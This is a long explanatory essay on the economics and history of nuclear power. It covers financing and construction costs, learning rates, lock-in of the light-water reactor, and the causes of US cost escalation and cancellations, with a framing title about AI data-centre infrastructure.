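# Why nuclear power grew in some countries and stalled in others, and what that history implies for AI infrastructure

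## What determines the cost of nuclear power, and how its history can be compared

Nuclear power stations split atoms, usually uranium, and use the heat to make steam that turns a generator. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States opened the first ones in the 1950s, and by the 1970s most rich countries either had a nuclear programme or were planning one. Some then kept building for decades, while others stopped soon after their first large orders or closed working plants early. Countries whose programmes diverged often had similar incomes, similar engineers and even the same reactor designs. More recently, people have cited this history in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) and the data centres it needs, asking whether a country that rejects data centres now could cheaply reverse that decision later.

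### Who has reactors in 2026

World nuclear output reached a record 2,702 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, according to the *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. That was about 9% of the world's electricity, down from about 17% in the mid-1990s, because total supply has grown faster than nuclear output. The national figures below come from the association's *World Nuclear Power Reactors & Uranium Requirements*, except those for Germany and Italy, which no longer have reactors to list.

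| Country | Operable reactors | Capacity (GW) | Share of electricity, 2025 | Under construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 94 | 97.0 | 17.7% | 0 |
| China | 65 | 65.1 | 5.0% | 38 |
| France | 57 | 63.0 | 68.1% | 0 |
| Japan | 33 | 31.7 | 9.4% | 2 (both suspended) |
| South Korea | 26 | 25.6 | 31.0% | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 9 | 5.9 | 10.7% | 2 |
| Germany | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Italy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

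France gets two-thirds of its electricity from reactors. Italy, a neighbor of similar wealth, closed its last one in 1990. Germany closed its last three in April 2023, and Taiwan completed its phase-out in 2025, according to the German reactor-safety institute GRS. Denmark, Ireland, Portugal and Australia never had a power reactor. Austria finished one at Zwentendorf but voted in a 1978 referendum not to switch it on.

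Of the reactors that started construction in the past decade, 94% were of Chinese or Russian design, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Global Energy Review 2026*. Russian firms are also building reactors in countries new to nuclear power. Bangladesh connected its first reactor, Rooppur 1, to the grid on 17 November 2026; it supplied 350 of its 1,200 megawatts that day, and a ten-month trial run will follow, according to Xinhua's *Bangladeshi first nuclear power unit joins national grid* (2026). Egypt, Türkiye and Uzbekistan are building their first plants, all with Russian suppliers.

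The number of reactors in the world depends on whether idle ones are counted. The World Nuclear Association lists 443 operable reactors, a figure from before the Rooppur plant was connected. It calls a reactor operable if it is connected to the grid, even if it is not running. The *World Nuclear Industry Status Report*, an independent annual survey, excludes reactors in long-term outage and counts 411 for July 2026. The anti-nuclear campaigner Jim Green (2026), in *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight*, repeats that figure and says that 18 of the 30 idle reactors are Japanese. Counts of reactors under construction also differ, partly because of suspended projects. The association counts 79, the International Atomic Energy Agency 77 in its July list, and the status report 73. All three are far below the 234 that Green gives for 1979.

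### Why construction and its financing dominate the cost

A finished nuclear plant is cheap to run, and most of the cost of its electricity is investment. *Unlocking Reductions in the Construction Costs of Nuclear* (2020), a report by the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD group of mostly rich countries, estimates that investment makes up 72% of the cost, operation and maintenance about 17%, and fuel about 11%. For a gas plant, investment makes up 19% and fuel 69%. The nuclear investment share depends on the assumptions but is usually between 60 and 80%. World Nuclear Association's *Economics of Nuclear Power* gives "at least 60%", and the NEA gets 78% when it assumes a higher cost of capital.

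The cost of nuclear power varies because much of the investment in a plant goes to financing. *Overnight cost* is what a plant would cost without interest, as if it were built in one night. It covers equipment, labour, engineering, the owner's expenses and an allowance for unexpected costs, and is usually quoted per kilowatt of capacity. In a 2020 comparison by the NEA and the IEA, it ranged from $2,157 per kilowatt in South Korea to $6,920 in Slovakia. *Interest during construction* is the financing charge that builds up before the plant sells any electricity. The *cost of capital* is the yearly return that lenders and investors require. If half the money is a loan at 4% and half comes from shareholders who want 12%, the cost of capital is 8%.

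Suppose a plant of 1 gigawatt has an overnight cost of $6 billion, which its builders spend evenly over *T* years at a cost of capital *i*. A dollar spent on the first day gathers interest for all *T* years and a dollar spent on the last day gathers none. Adding up what every dollar has grown to by opening day gives

final cost = overnight cost × ((1 + i)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1 + i))

where ln is the natural logarithm.

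| Years to build | Cost of capital | Cost on opening day | Capital charge per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | $6.6 billion | $32 |
| 12 | 3% | $7.2 billion | $35 |
| 6 | 10% | $8.1 billion | $109 |
| 12 | 10% | $11.2 billion | $151 |

Doubling the building time at 3% interest adds $0.6 billion. Raising the rate to 10% on a six-year build adds $1.5 billion. Doing both adds more than $4.6 billion, over twice the sum of the separate effects, because interest compounds at the higher rate over the extra years.

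The last column spreads the plant's cost at opening over sixty years of equal payments at the same rate, with the plant running at 85% of capacity (NEA's own lifetime and load factor). The same $6 billion of materials and labor ends up costing the customer either $32 or $151 per megawatt-hour, before fuel. This is why financing accounts for two-thirds of the cost of nuclear electricity at a 9% cost of capital, and under a third at 3%, according to a later NEA study cited in Power Magazine's *Financing the Nuclear Renaissance*.

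Both building times in the example are realistic. Of the three reactors that the World Nuclear Association lists as joining the grid in 2025, Zhangzhou 2 in China took 62 months to build and Rajasthan 7 in India took 163. If anything, the example understates the cost of delay, because it holds the overnight cost fixed. In practice, a late plant usually has a higher overnight cost too, because the builder keeps paying for idle crews and cranes. The NEA cites a French calculation in which a three-year delay pushes back the break-even point by about ten years.

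Who lends, and on what security, therefore matters a great deal. The IEA's *The Path to a New Era for Nuclear Energy* (2025) reports that governments finance most nuclear investment through state-owned utilities. Where the state takes on the construction risk, a project can borrow almost as cheaply as the state. A private company selling into an open electricity market is in a much worse position because about 85% of a nuclear plant's costs are fixed, against 25% for gas. When prices fall, the owner of a gas plant can shut it down and stop buying fuel, while the owner of a nuclear plant must still pay nearly all of its costs.

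It is debatable how much cheap government financing really saves. When a government accepts the risk of a cost overrun, it passes that risk to taxpayers or electricity customers. When one country's nuclear electricity looks much cheaper than another's, part of the gap may be risk that is not included in the price.

### Learning, and its opposite

In many industries unit costs fall with repetition. The *learning rate* is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles:

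cost of unit n = cost of unit 1 × n^(log₂(1 − learning rate))

At a learning rate of 10%, the second unit costs 90% as much as the first, the fourth 81% and the eighth 73%. *Negative learning* is a rate below zero. At minus 10%, the eighth unit costs a third more than the first.

The overnight cost of nuclear plants rose in the United States but fell in South Korea. The US Energy Information Administration calculated that the American cost rose from $1,500 per kilowatt in the early 1960s to $4,000 in the mid-1970s, adjusted for inflation. A 2016 study from the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank, compared seven countries and found no learning rate intrinsic to the technology, according to the World Nuclear Association's summary.

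A learning rate is only a curve fitted to costs, though, and costs also fall for reasons that have little to do with learning. A vendor spends roughly $180–240 million licensing one design in one country, and building a second unit there spreads that cost over two reactors. Two identical reactors on a shared site cost about 15% less per kilowatt than a single one, by a Chinese estimate. Costs can rise even as crews improve, if later units have to meet stricter rules. It is also unclear whether *n* should count reactors of one design, reactors in one country, or reactors built by one firm.

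### Path dependence and lock-in

The NEA observes that countries that have built reactors without a break do not have the delays and overruns that affect first projects elsewhere. If experience lowers construction costs and lower costs bring more orders, a small early difference between two countries could widen by itself. That would be *path dependence*, where an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. *Lock-in* is the strong case, in which the cost of switching prevents a change, even to a better alternative.

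The best-known model of the idea comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each buyer chooses whichever is better for them at the time and never switches. Arthur then adds increasing returns, meaning that every adoption makes that technology a little more attractive to the next buyer because there are more trained people, more suppliers and fewer unsolved problems.

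Suppose one kind of buyer values technology A at 10 and B at 8, the other kind values A at 8 and B at 10, and each past adoption adds 0.1 to a technology's value. At first all buyers follow their own taste, so A's lead over B rises and falls like a running tally of coin tosses. But once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even the buyers who prefer B do better with A, so everyone chooses A and its lead keeps growing. Arthur proved that the market is certain to lock in to one technology, though no one can predict which. It can lock in to A even if B would have improved faster with use. Without increasing returns, there is no such threshold, so early luck averages out and each technology ends up with about half the buyers.

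In Arthur's model, buyers are short-sighted and nobody owns either technology. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged these assumptions in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). They argued that buyers can look ahead and that the owner of a better technology has every reason to subsidise early adopters, so people should rarely be stuck with something knowably and fixably worse. Reactor buyers were few and large, and many were governments. A government can pay to switch to a better technology, but it can also fund a worse one for twenty years.

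Lock-in might apply both to the type of reactor and to whether a country builds at all. For the second, the NEA describes a plausible loop in which overruns frighten investors, investors demand higher returns, the next plant costs more and loses its funding, and skills are lost. But perhaps the countries that kept building were good at it, or had cheap state money, from the start. Continuity would then be more a result of low costs than a cause of them.

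### Rival explanations and how to test them

Six explanations for the divergence recur, and most of them act through the quantities above. Regulation can raise overnight cost by requiring extra equipment and *backfits* (changes to a plant already built or under construction), and it can lengthen construction. Financing sets the cost of capital. Electricity demand determines whether anyone needs the plant once it is ready. Touran (2020), in *Economics of nuclear power*, notes that American consumption was growing 7% a year when utilities ordered their first hundred or so reactors, and that growth slowed sharply in the 1970s. Learning depends on design and standardisation, and Touran, a nuclear engineer, contrasts the American experience with the single-design approach of France and South Korea. Accidents and protest can slow a project or lead to a vote that ends a programme. State capacity,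 the vaguest of the six, is roughly a government's ability to choose a plan, keep to it and carry the risk.

These causes overlap. An accident may raise costs by leading to stricter rules, which delay construction and so add interest. Disagreements about the main cause are therefore sometimes only about which step in this sequence to name.

The claim that any of them made the difference is a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened if one earlier condition had been different. Such a claim can't be tested directly, so the most common approach is to compare countries that were alike beforehand but differed in the suspected cause, such as France and Italy. With so few countries to choose from, any pair will also differ in some other way. A comparison within one country can be more informative. American coal plants faced the same inflation and interest rates as nuclear plants,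 so they serve as a rough control. Their costs rose too. Touran reports that scrubbers, which clean the exhaust gas, added 26% to coal plants' capital cost.

Timing is cruder evidence but hard to dispute. If orders had already collapsed before an accident, the accident did not cause the collapse, though it may well have prevented a recovery. Natural experiments are rarer and need a shock whose cause is unrelated to what is being studied. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan was such a shock for European governments, whose own reactors had not changed.

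The remaining method is to model costs by extending an old trend past the point where it broke. The results depend heavily on the assumed learning rate. At a rate of 10%, a programme's hundredth reactor costs half as much as its first; at minus 10%, it costs nearly twice as much. Anyone who uses the rate from a country that kept building has to explain why a country that stopped would have matched it.

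## How the light-water reactor became the standard design

Economists who write about lock-in often cite nuclear reactors, because most of the world's reactors follow one basic design that the US Navy adopted for submarines in the early 1950s.

A reactor needs fuel, a coolant to carry heat away and, in most designs, a moderator, which slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. A *light-water reactor* uses ordinary water as both coolant and moderator. Water is cheap, but it absorbs enough neutrons that the fuel must be enriched. Enrichment is an expensive process that raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. Graphite and heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen) absorb fewer neutrons, so reactors that use them can run on natural uranium. The United States had large enrichment plants from its bomb programme, while most other countries had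 none.

In the early 1950s nobody knew which reactor design would make the cheapest electricity, so the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, tried many. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) lists more than twenty experimental power reactors that the AEC and its partners started between 1951 and 1969, including one with its uranium dissolved in water and one that ran on molten plutonium. From 1955 the AEC also helped utilities build demonstration plants by providing research, free use of fuel or a reactor that the AEC owned.

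| Type | Coolant | Moderator | Demonstration plant | Operated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurised water | Water, kept from boiling by high pressure | Water | Yankee Rowe, Massachusetts | 1961–1991 |
| Boiling water | Water that boils in the core | Water | Dresden 1, Illinois | 1959–1978 |
| Sodium-graphite | Liquid sodium | Graphite | Hallam, Nebraska | 1962–1964 |
| Organic | Oil-like liquid | The same liquid | Piqua, Ohio | 1963–1966 |
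| Heavy water | Heavy water | Heavy water | Carolinas-Virginia, South Carolina | 1963–1967 |
| Fast breeder | Liquid sodium | None | Fermi 1, Michigan | 1963–1972 |
| High-temperature gas | Helium | Graphite | Peach Bottom 1, Pennsylvania | 1967–1974 |

In the table, only the two light-water plants lasted more than ten years. Some light-water plants also failed. Pathfinder, a boiling-water plant in South Dakota with an extra system for superheating the steam, never entered commercial operation.

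### Submarines, Shippingport and Europe

By the time utilities built these plants, the Navy had been funding light-water reactors for years, for good reasons that had nothing to do with the price of electricity. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, chose pressurised water for the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, which began its sea trials in January 1955. Engineers already knew how to make strong pressure vessels from long experience with steam and chemical plants, according to Atomic Insights' *Pressurized Water*. As a back-up, the Navy put a sodium-cooled reactor in its second nuclear submarine, the *Seawolf*, because General Electric (GE) had a sodium project well under way and saw commercial potential in it. Rickover then told Congress that sodium, which reacts violently with water, was too dangerous for a ship. The *Seawolf*'s reactor compartment was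 big enough to take a water-cooled replacement, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Seawolf Tries Sodium*.

Rickover's organisation also built the first full-scale American civilian plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, with Westinghouse as the main contractor. Work began in September 1954. According to *Nuclear Navy*, the official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974), the Eisenhower administration wanted a showpiece for Atoms for Peace, the president's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology, and the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, wanted to open a plant before the British opened theirs at Calder Hall. When the managers fixed the schedule in March 1955, the design was 15% complete. The estimated cost of the nuclear part rose from $37.7 million to $55 million, and Calder Hall opened more than a year before Shippingport, which reached its full 60 megawatts in December 1957.

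Atoms for Peace also took the design abroad. Under a 1958 agreement with Euratom, the atomic energy body of six European countries, the United States offered cheap loans and a guaranteed supply of enriched uranium for plants of types already well developed in America, which in practice meant light water. Only three plants were built under the agreement, in Italy, in West Germany and on the French-Belgian border. But it gave European firms experience with the American design and removed one objection to it, that a buyer without an enrichment plant could not be sure of fuel. Di Nucci's *From Military to Early Civilian Applications* attributes light water's early success to a mixture of military research and close ties between industry and government.

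### "Too cheap to meter"

In the month of the Shippingport ceremony, Strauss told a meeting of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". Critics have quoted the phrase ever since as a promise the nuclear industry broke. The industry's defenders reply that Strauss meant fusion, the joining of light atoms, which the AEC was then researching in secret. A 1980 article from the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, made that case with testimony from Strauss's son and former AEC staff.

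*Too Cheap to Meter*, by Nuclear Regulatory Commission historian Thomas Wellock, mostly settles whether Strauss's prediction was secretly about fusion. Wellock found nothing in Strauss's papers to suggest that it was, and the speech itself dealt with fission. A few days later, reporters on the radio programme *Meet the Press* asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors. He repeated the prediction and said that the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect.

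When Strauss told science writers that electricity would be "too cheap to meter", he said he was predicting as a private person, and the power industry disliked the phrase. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a "delusion", and the president of a Cleveland utility pointed out that fuel was a small part of a customer's bill. He was right, because even with free fuel, customers would still have to pay for building the plant. Utilities ordered reactors a decade later, after GE quoted a price, so the phrase does little to explain their decision.

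### The turnkey plants

By 1962 the light-water reactor was the most promising type, but the small plants built so far were too expensive to compete with coal, and orders had stopped. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) describes how they resumed. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy set aside $20 million to help with two larger plants, which Westinghouse sold for about $180 per kilowatt after the subsidy, compared with $110–160 for coal plants. Then in December 1963 GE agreed to build Oyster Creek in New Jersey for $132 per kilowatt, with no subsidy. At that price, nuclear power's lower fuel costs made it cheaper than coal at that site.

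Oyster Creek was a *turnkey* plant, meaning the vendor designed it, built it, got it licensed and handed it over at a fixed price. GE, Westinghouse and some smaller firms offered such contracts for two and a half years, and utilities signed thirteen (or fourteen, counting one with a capped price). GE stopped offering them in June 1966.

The thirteen plants cost much more to build than utilities paid for them. Utilities reported paying $1.25 billion, while an AEC cost model put the construction cost at $2.33 billion. Montgomery and Quirk call the loss of about $1.1 billion an educated guess, though company executives gave a similar figure. Devanney, a nuclear advocate, suggests in the essay *Where did the turnkey contracts go* that the loss at Oyster Creek was far smaller, with perhaps $90 million spent on a $60 million contract. Devanney says vendors accepted the loss to win profitable fuel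 contracts.

Utilities took the turnkey prices as a guide to what a reactor cost. They ordered none in 1964, seven in 1965 and about fifty in 1966 and 1967 combined. Almost all of those fifty had no fixed price. Utilities that ordered non-turnkey plants in 1966 expected to pay an average of $122 per kilowatt. By 1976 the estimate for the same plants was $429, an increase far greater than general inflation.

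Daniel Pope, in *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*, calls the turnkey plants loss leaders that the vendors never expected to profit from. Montgomery and Quirk doubt that the losses were so deliberate. Westinghouse blamed its overruns partly on wages, which rose about 5% a year until 1967 and 30% a year afterwards, and neither vendor could have foreseen that better than its customers. Utilities had their own reasons to buy. A reactor protected them against rising coal prices, and because regulators let a utility earn a return on its capital, an expensive plant increased its permitted profit. AIER (2026), a paper from an American free-market think tank, describes this arrangement as a de facto insurance policy for buyers of experimental technology. The vendors' losses were public. GE told shareholders in 1967 that its early nuclear contracts were still hurting earnings, and coal industry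 lobbyists publicized the evidence.

### Cowan's argument

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), by the economist Robin Cowan, made this history the standard example of lock-in. Like Arthur's model, Cowan's argument assumes that returns increase with adoption, and it adds uncertainty about which technology is best.

In the 1950s, engineers could find out how good a reactor type was only by building some. They improved the design by learning from each plant's faults, and buyers learned what to expect. The type that went first therefore became better and more familiar, so a cautious buyer would choose it over an equally promising rival. The Navy gave light water that head start. Light water was entrenched by the time other types were ready for the civilian market, although Cowan writes that people considered it inferior.

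Suppose the first light-water plant costs 140, the first plant of a rival type costs 120, and both types get 10% cheaper with each doubling of the number built. If equal numbers of each were built, the rival would be cheaper. But after eight light-water plants, the ninth costs 100, while the first rival plant still costs 120. The rival falls below 100 only at its fourth plant, so its first three buyers must together pay about 30 extra. No single utility has a reason to bear that cost to make plants cheaper for later buyers.

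Liebowitz and Margolis argued that a rival technology's vendor might subsidise its first buyers. The turnkey contracts were such a subsidy, but for the light-water reactor, which was already ahead. General Atomics, which made helium-cooled reactors, also offered fixed prices. The one commercial plant it completed in the United States, Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, ran badly and closed in 1989.

Cowan's mechanism fits the rush of reactor orders in the 1960s less well than it fits the 1950s. Learning by use requires operating plants, but according to Gillespie and colleagues, American utilities had already ordered another 70 gigawatts, over 70% of the nuclear capacity the country operates today, by the time the first full-scale commercial light-water plants came online. The utilities were relying on small demonstration plants and on price guarantees from GE and Westinghouse.

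### Was another type better?

Cowan's word "inferior" matters because being stuck with the best available design does no harm. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), a blog post on the philosophy of social science, goes further than Cowan and states that light water blocked designs that were "both safer and more economical". The American trials don't support "more economical", since Gillespie and colleagues conclude that light water won because it was the cheapest and most reliable type in the AEC's own experiments and demonstrations. This doesn't refute Cowan, because light water entered those trials with the Navy's help, and a rival design on its first attempt might well have improved by its fourth. The trials do show that the AEC gave several rivals a real chance.

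Better evidence comes from countries that went on building other types. All of Canada's power reactors are CANDUs, a heavy-water design developed there. They run on natural uranium and can be refuelled without shutting down, but they need a large stock of costly heavy water. India also built a heavy-water fleet. Eight of Britain's nine remaining reactors are gas-cooled, and the newest is a pressurised-water plant. France had working gas-graphite reactors of its own but switched to the American design around 1970.

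The lock-in was incomplete, since light water did not displace designs backed by a government and a domestic industry, at least not at once. DeLeon (1976), in *A Cross-National Comparison of Nuclear Reactor Development Strategies*, concluded that a reactor type spread widely only where government developers, utilities and manufacturers worked closely together. That would explain why Canada kept its own design, with no need for increasing returns as a cause. It explains less well why countries without their own design mostly chose light water, and in those countries light water's head start probably did matter.

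None of the surviving alternatives has proved clearly cheaper than light water. Heavy water is the best candidate for an equally good design, but Canada's experience with it does not show that the world chose badly. Molten-salt and helium-cooled reactors might have been better, but too few were built to tell.

### A locked-in design and a locked-in cost

People often treat two claims as one, that light water shut out other designs and that this choice made nuclear power expensive. According to Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian argued something close to this combined claim in *Light Water* (1978), giving the focus on light water as a major reason for the industry's decline.

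The first claim is largely right. The *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* recounts that when American utility executives later set out what they wanted from a new generation of reactors, they asked for simpler and safer plants and rejected every radical departure from light water. The second claim has a serious problem, because South Korea built light-water reactors at falling cost. Jessica Lovering, who led the Breakthrough Institute's seven-country comparison, told Davis for *Nuclear Plant Costs* (2016) that each country's costs reflected its industrial policy and markets at the time.

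A weaker version of the cost claim may be true. Light-water cores produce a lot of heat in a small space, which is useful in a submarine, but the fuel can melt quickly if the water escapes. A plant on land therefore needs elaborate emergency cooling. Davis reports that the AEC found nuclear plant costs rose 15–20% between March 1967 and March 1968, partly because interpretations of safety requirements changed. A helium-cooled reactor, which heats up more slowly, might have needed fewer added safety systems. But the AEC also attributed the increase to wages, materials, interest rates and longer construction schedules, which would have raised the cost of any large plant.

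If the Navy had chosen gas cooling and American utilities had bought gas-cooled reactors in the 1960s, costs would very likely still have risen steeply. Utilities would have ordered dozens of large plants before any had run, attracted by prices below cost, and then built them through the inflation of the 1970s. The commitment to build also proved much easier to reverse than the choice of design. In 1975 and 1976, American utilities cancelled sixteen reactors and ordered seven.

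## The United States: rising costs, cancelled orders and the attempt to restart

American utilities ordered roughly 250 power reactors and cancelled almost half of them. The first wave came in 1966 and 1967, when utilities ordered about fifty reactors after turnkey contracts had made nuclear power look cheap. After a lull, a second wave added 196 orders by 1974, according to The New Atlantis' *A Nuclear Renaissance?* Orders peaked in 1973 at about forty. The AEC expected a thousand reactors by 2000.

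Westinghouse and General Electric sold 115 reactors between 1970 and 1974 but only thirteen in the next four years, and nobody ordered any after 1978. Utilities later cancelled all thirteen, along with every reactor they had ordered in 1974, so every American plant completed from that generation was ordered by 1973. Utilities cancelled 67 projects between 1979 and 1988, but in the 1980s they also finished more than forty reactors begun years earlier.

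Those last plants cost far more than the first ones. *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (Institute for Progress, 2023) puts the overnight cost of plants begun in the late 1960s at $1,000 per kilowatt or less in 2010 dollars, and the cost of plants begun ten years later at up to nine times as much. Average construction time also rose, from seven years before 1979 to twelve by 1990 (Nivola, *The Political Economy of Nuclear Energy in the United States*, 2004).

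### Rules that changed during construction

Most accounts of the cost rise start with regulation, which grew quickly in the 1970s and applied to plants that were already half built.

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from 1970, required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects. The AEC read this duty narrowly. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued, and in 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC itself had to weigh each plant's environmental costs, including for plants that already had construction permits. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites a count of 88 reactors affected by the ruling. Construction permits, which had taken less than a year to get in the turnkey years, now required a long environmental review first.

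Safety requirements multiplied at the same time. The AEC and its successor from 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), issued regulatory guides, which describe the designs and building methods the regulator will accept. Their number rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) by the energy analyst Charles Komanoff. His statistical study of 46 reactors remains the usual starting point on American costs. Builders had to strengthen structures against earthquakes, put barriers between main and back-up equipment so that one fire or flood could not disable both, and shield equipment from flying fragments of broken machinery.

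The Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade group, estimated that such changes doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed per unit of capacity over the decade and tripled the design work. A 1980 Oak Ridge estimate put the increase in materials at only 25–50%. Labour added more to the cost of a plant than materials did. The engineering firm United Engineers and Constructors estimated that between 1976 and 1988 the labour cost of building a plant rose 18.7% a year, or nearly eightfold in total, while the material cost rose 7.7% a year, or less than two-and-a-half-fold. Over half of the labour bill went to engineers, supervisors, inspectors and other professionals.

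Backfits explain much of that. If a new rule requires an extra cooling pipe while a plant is still being designed, the designer can add it to the drawings. If the plant is half built, the pipe may have to pass through a steel beam that is already in place, and an engineer has to work out whether the beam can take a hole. If it can't, the designers must reroute the piping, which disrupts other crews' work nearby. On a site with up to 5,000 workers, a lot of people can end up waiting. A 1980 study cited by Institute for Progress found that craft workers on nuclear sites lost 11 hours a week to missing tools and materials, 8 to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and nearly 6 to redoing work.

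Because backfits meant that nobody could know in advance what a finished plant would include, builders often worked on *cost-plus* contracts, under which the owner pays whatever the work costs plus a fee. Utilities therefore bore the overruns that vendors had borne under turnkey contracts, and builders had little reason to economise.

Quality-assurance rules slowed the work even where the design stayed the same. When a pipe and a cable tray collide on an ordinary building site, the crew moves one of them. At Diablo Canyon in California, the crew had to tag the conflict, send it to an engineer and wait days or weeks for an approved drawing, moving to another job and back in the meantime. This happened thousands of times. The builders also kept a record for every foot of safety-related wire, including the reel it came from and who installed it. By one estimate, quality control accounts for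 23% of the cost of concrete in a nuclear plant and 41% of the cost of structural steel, although the reinforcing steel is the same as in ordinary buildings. Many manufacturers decided the paperwork wasn't worth it, so fewer suppliers competed for the work.

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Nobody was hurt, and later studies found no health effects nearby. But the NRC required changes across the industry, including at plants under construction. Reactors that were under construction at the time and later opened had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build, according to figures Pielke takes from the Breakthrough Institute's seven-country study.

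That comparison almost certainly overstates the effect of the accident. Reactors still unfinished in March 1979 were more likely than average to be slow projects, and had probably started under the stricter rules of the mid-1970s. Estimates of the direct effect vary widely. The Institute for Progress estimates an extra 10% on labour and 15% on materials for a new plant, while Nivola quotes an estimate that the new standards accounted for up to 60% of capital cost.

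### The hazards behind the rules

Some of the rules addressed dangers that the first designers had missed. According to the Institute for Progress, designers had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a reactor at Bodega Bay in California, near the San Andreas fault. Later analysis showed that severe earthquakes were possible in many more places than previously assumed. The same thing happened with tornadoes after a utility applied to build in an area where they were common. In 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cables, disabling much of a running reactor's emergency cooling. The fire showed that the rules on separating cables guarded against a real danger.

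Engineers also underestimated how likely a meltdown was. The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975, put the chance at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) lists gaps in the study, including uncertain data on equipment reliability and the failure to count earthquakes and ageing parts as causes. By the time of Three Mile Island, American power reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years. If the 1975 estimate had been right, the chance of a meltdown by then would have been 2 or 3%. A single accident can't prove the estimate wrong, but it was a good reason to distrust it. The NRC had already begun to distance itself from the study in January 1979.

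Some of these rules may not have been worth their cost. An engineer quoted by the Institute for Progress says that reactor design, safety systems and operator training matter much more for safety than the strict paperwork required for manufactured parts, and that the paperwork accounts for most of the cost. If that is right, a regulator could have applied the lessons of Bodega Bay and Browns Ferry at a much lower cost.

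### Demand, interest rates and fifty owners

Nivola, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, attributes the halt in reactor orders around 1974 mainly to slower growth in demand. After the energy crisis of 1973–74, growth in American electricity consumption fell from nearly 7% a year to about 3%. Regulation does not explain why utilities stopped ordering, because the costs of the later plants were still unknown.

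That difference becomes large over the time it takes to build a reactor. A utility that sold 100 units of electricity in 1972 and expected 7% annual growth had to plan for 225 units in 1984. At 3% it would sell 143, so it needed only about a third of the extra capacity it had planned. Cancelling reactors was the sensible response, whatever the regulator did. The timing supports Nivola's argument, since orders fell sharply and utilities cancelled dozens of reactors before Three Mile Island. After the accident, orders also stopped in all but three of the other OECD countries, under very different regulators.

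Slow growth in electricity demand explains the cancelled orders much better than it explains the rising costs. It does not directly make a reactor nine times more expensive to build per kilowatt. It may have raised costs indirectly, because a utility that no longer needed a plant on time had less reason to hurry, and a slow project still has to pay its supervisors.

High interest rates hurt both the finished plants and the cancelled ones. The rate that American banks charged their best customers passed 20% in 1980. By the formula given earlier, a plant built over six years at a cost of capital of 8% costs 27% more on opening day than its overnight cost. One built over twelve years at 14% costs 143% more, though part of that is compensation for inflation, which also made the debt easier to repay. Long delays and high rates coincided at the end of the 1970s, which raised the cost of the plants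 completed in the 1980s.

The industry's fragmented structure made things worse. About fifty utilities owned reactors, many of them only one or two. They bought from four main vendors and usually hired separate firms to design the rest of the plant and manage construction. Even control rooms differed: a red light meant a closed valve in some and an abnormal condition in others, according to a former NRC project manager's reader comment on Pielke's essay. This fragmentation mattered because experience reduced costs when one organisation retained it. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) cites Komanoff's finding that costs fell 7% each time the number of plants designed by the same firm doubled. It also cites a government study of 67 reactors in which overnight cost was 35% lower where the utility managed construction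 itself, though the utilities that chose to do so were probably more competent.

State regulators then decided how much of the cost customers would pay. An American utility normally recovers the cost of a plant through its customers' bills, at rates that a state commission approves. This arrangement had once protected utilities that bought experimental reactors. But in the 1980s many commissions held *prudence reviews* to judge whether utilities had managed construction sensibly, and they refused to let utilities pass on billions of dollars that they judged wasted. Utilities learned that they could lose a great deal of money on a large plant even if they finished it.

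The best-known case is Seabrook, New Hampshire, where the Public Service Company of New Hampshire planned two reactors. In 1977 the Clamshell Alliance, a coalition of local and regional opponents committed to non-violence, occupied the site, and police arrested 1,414 people. The occupation became a model for protests elsewhere, but it did not stop construction. The lasting damage came from disputes over the plant's cooling water, which interrupted the work, and from financing problems. In 1979 New Hampshire barred the company from charging customers for plants that were not yet running, so it had to borrow to pay interest on its existing debt. The company filed for bankruptcy in January 1988. The first reactor opened in 1990, and the second was never finished.

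Opponents had more direct power at Shoreham on Long Island. The utility finished its reactor, but the county government and the governor, Mario Cuomo, refused to help plan for an evacuation. The plant never ran above 5% of its capacity.

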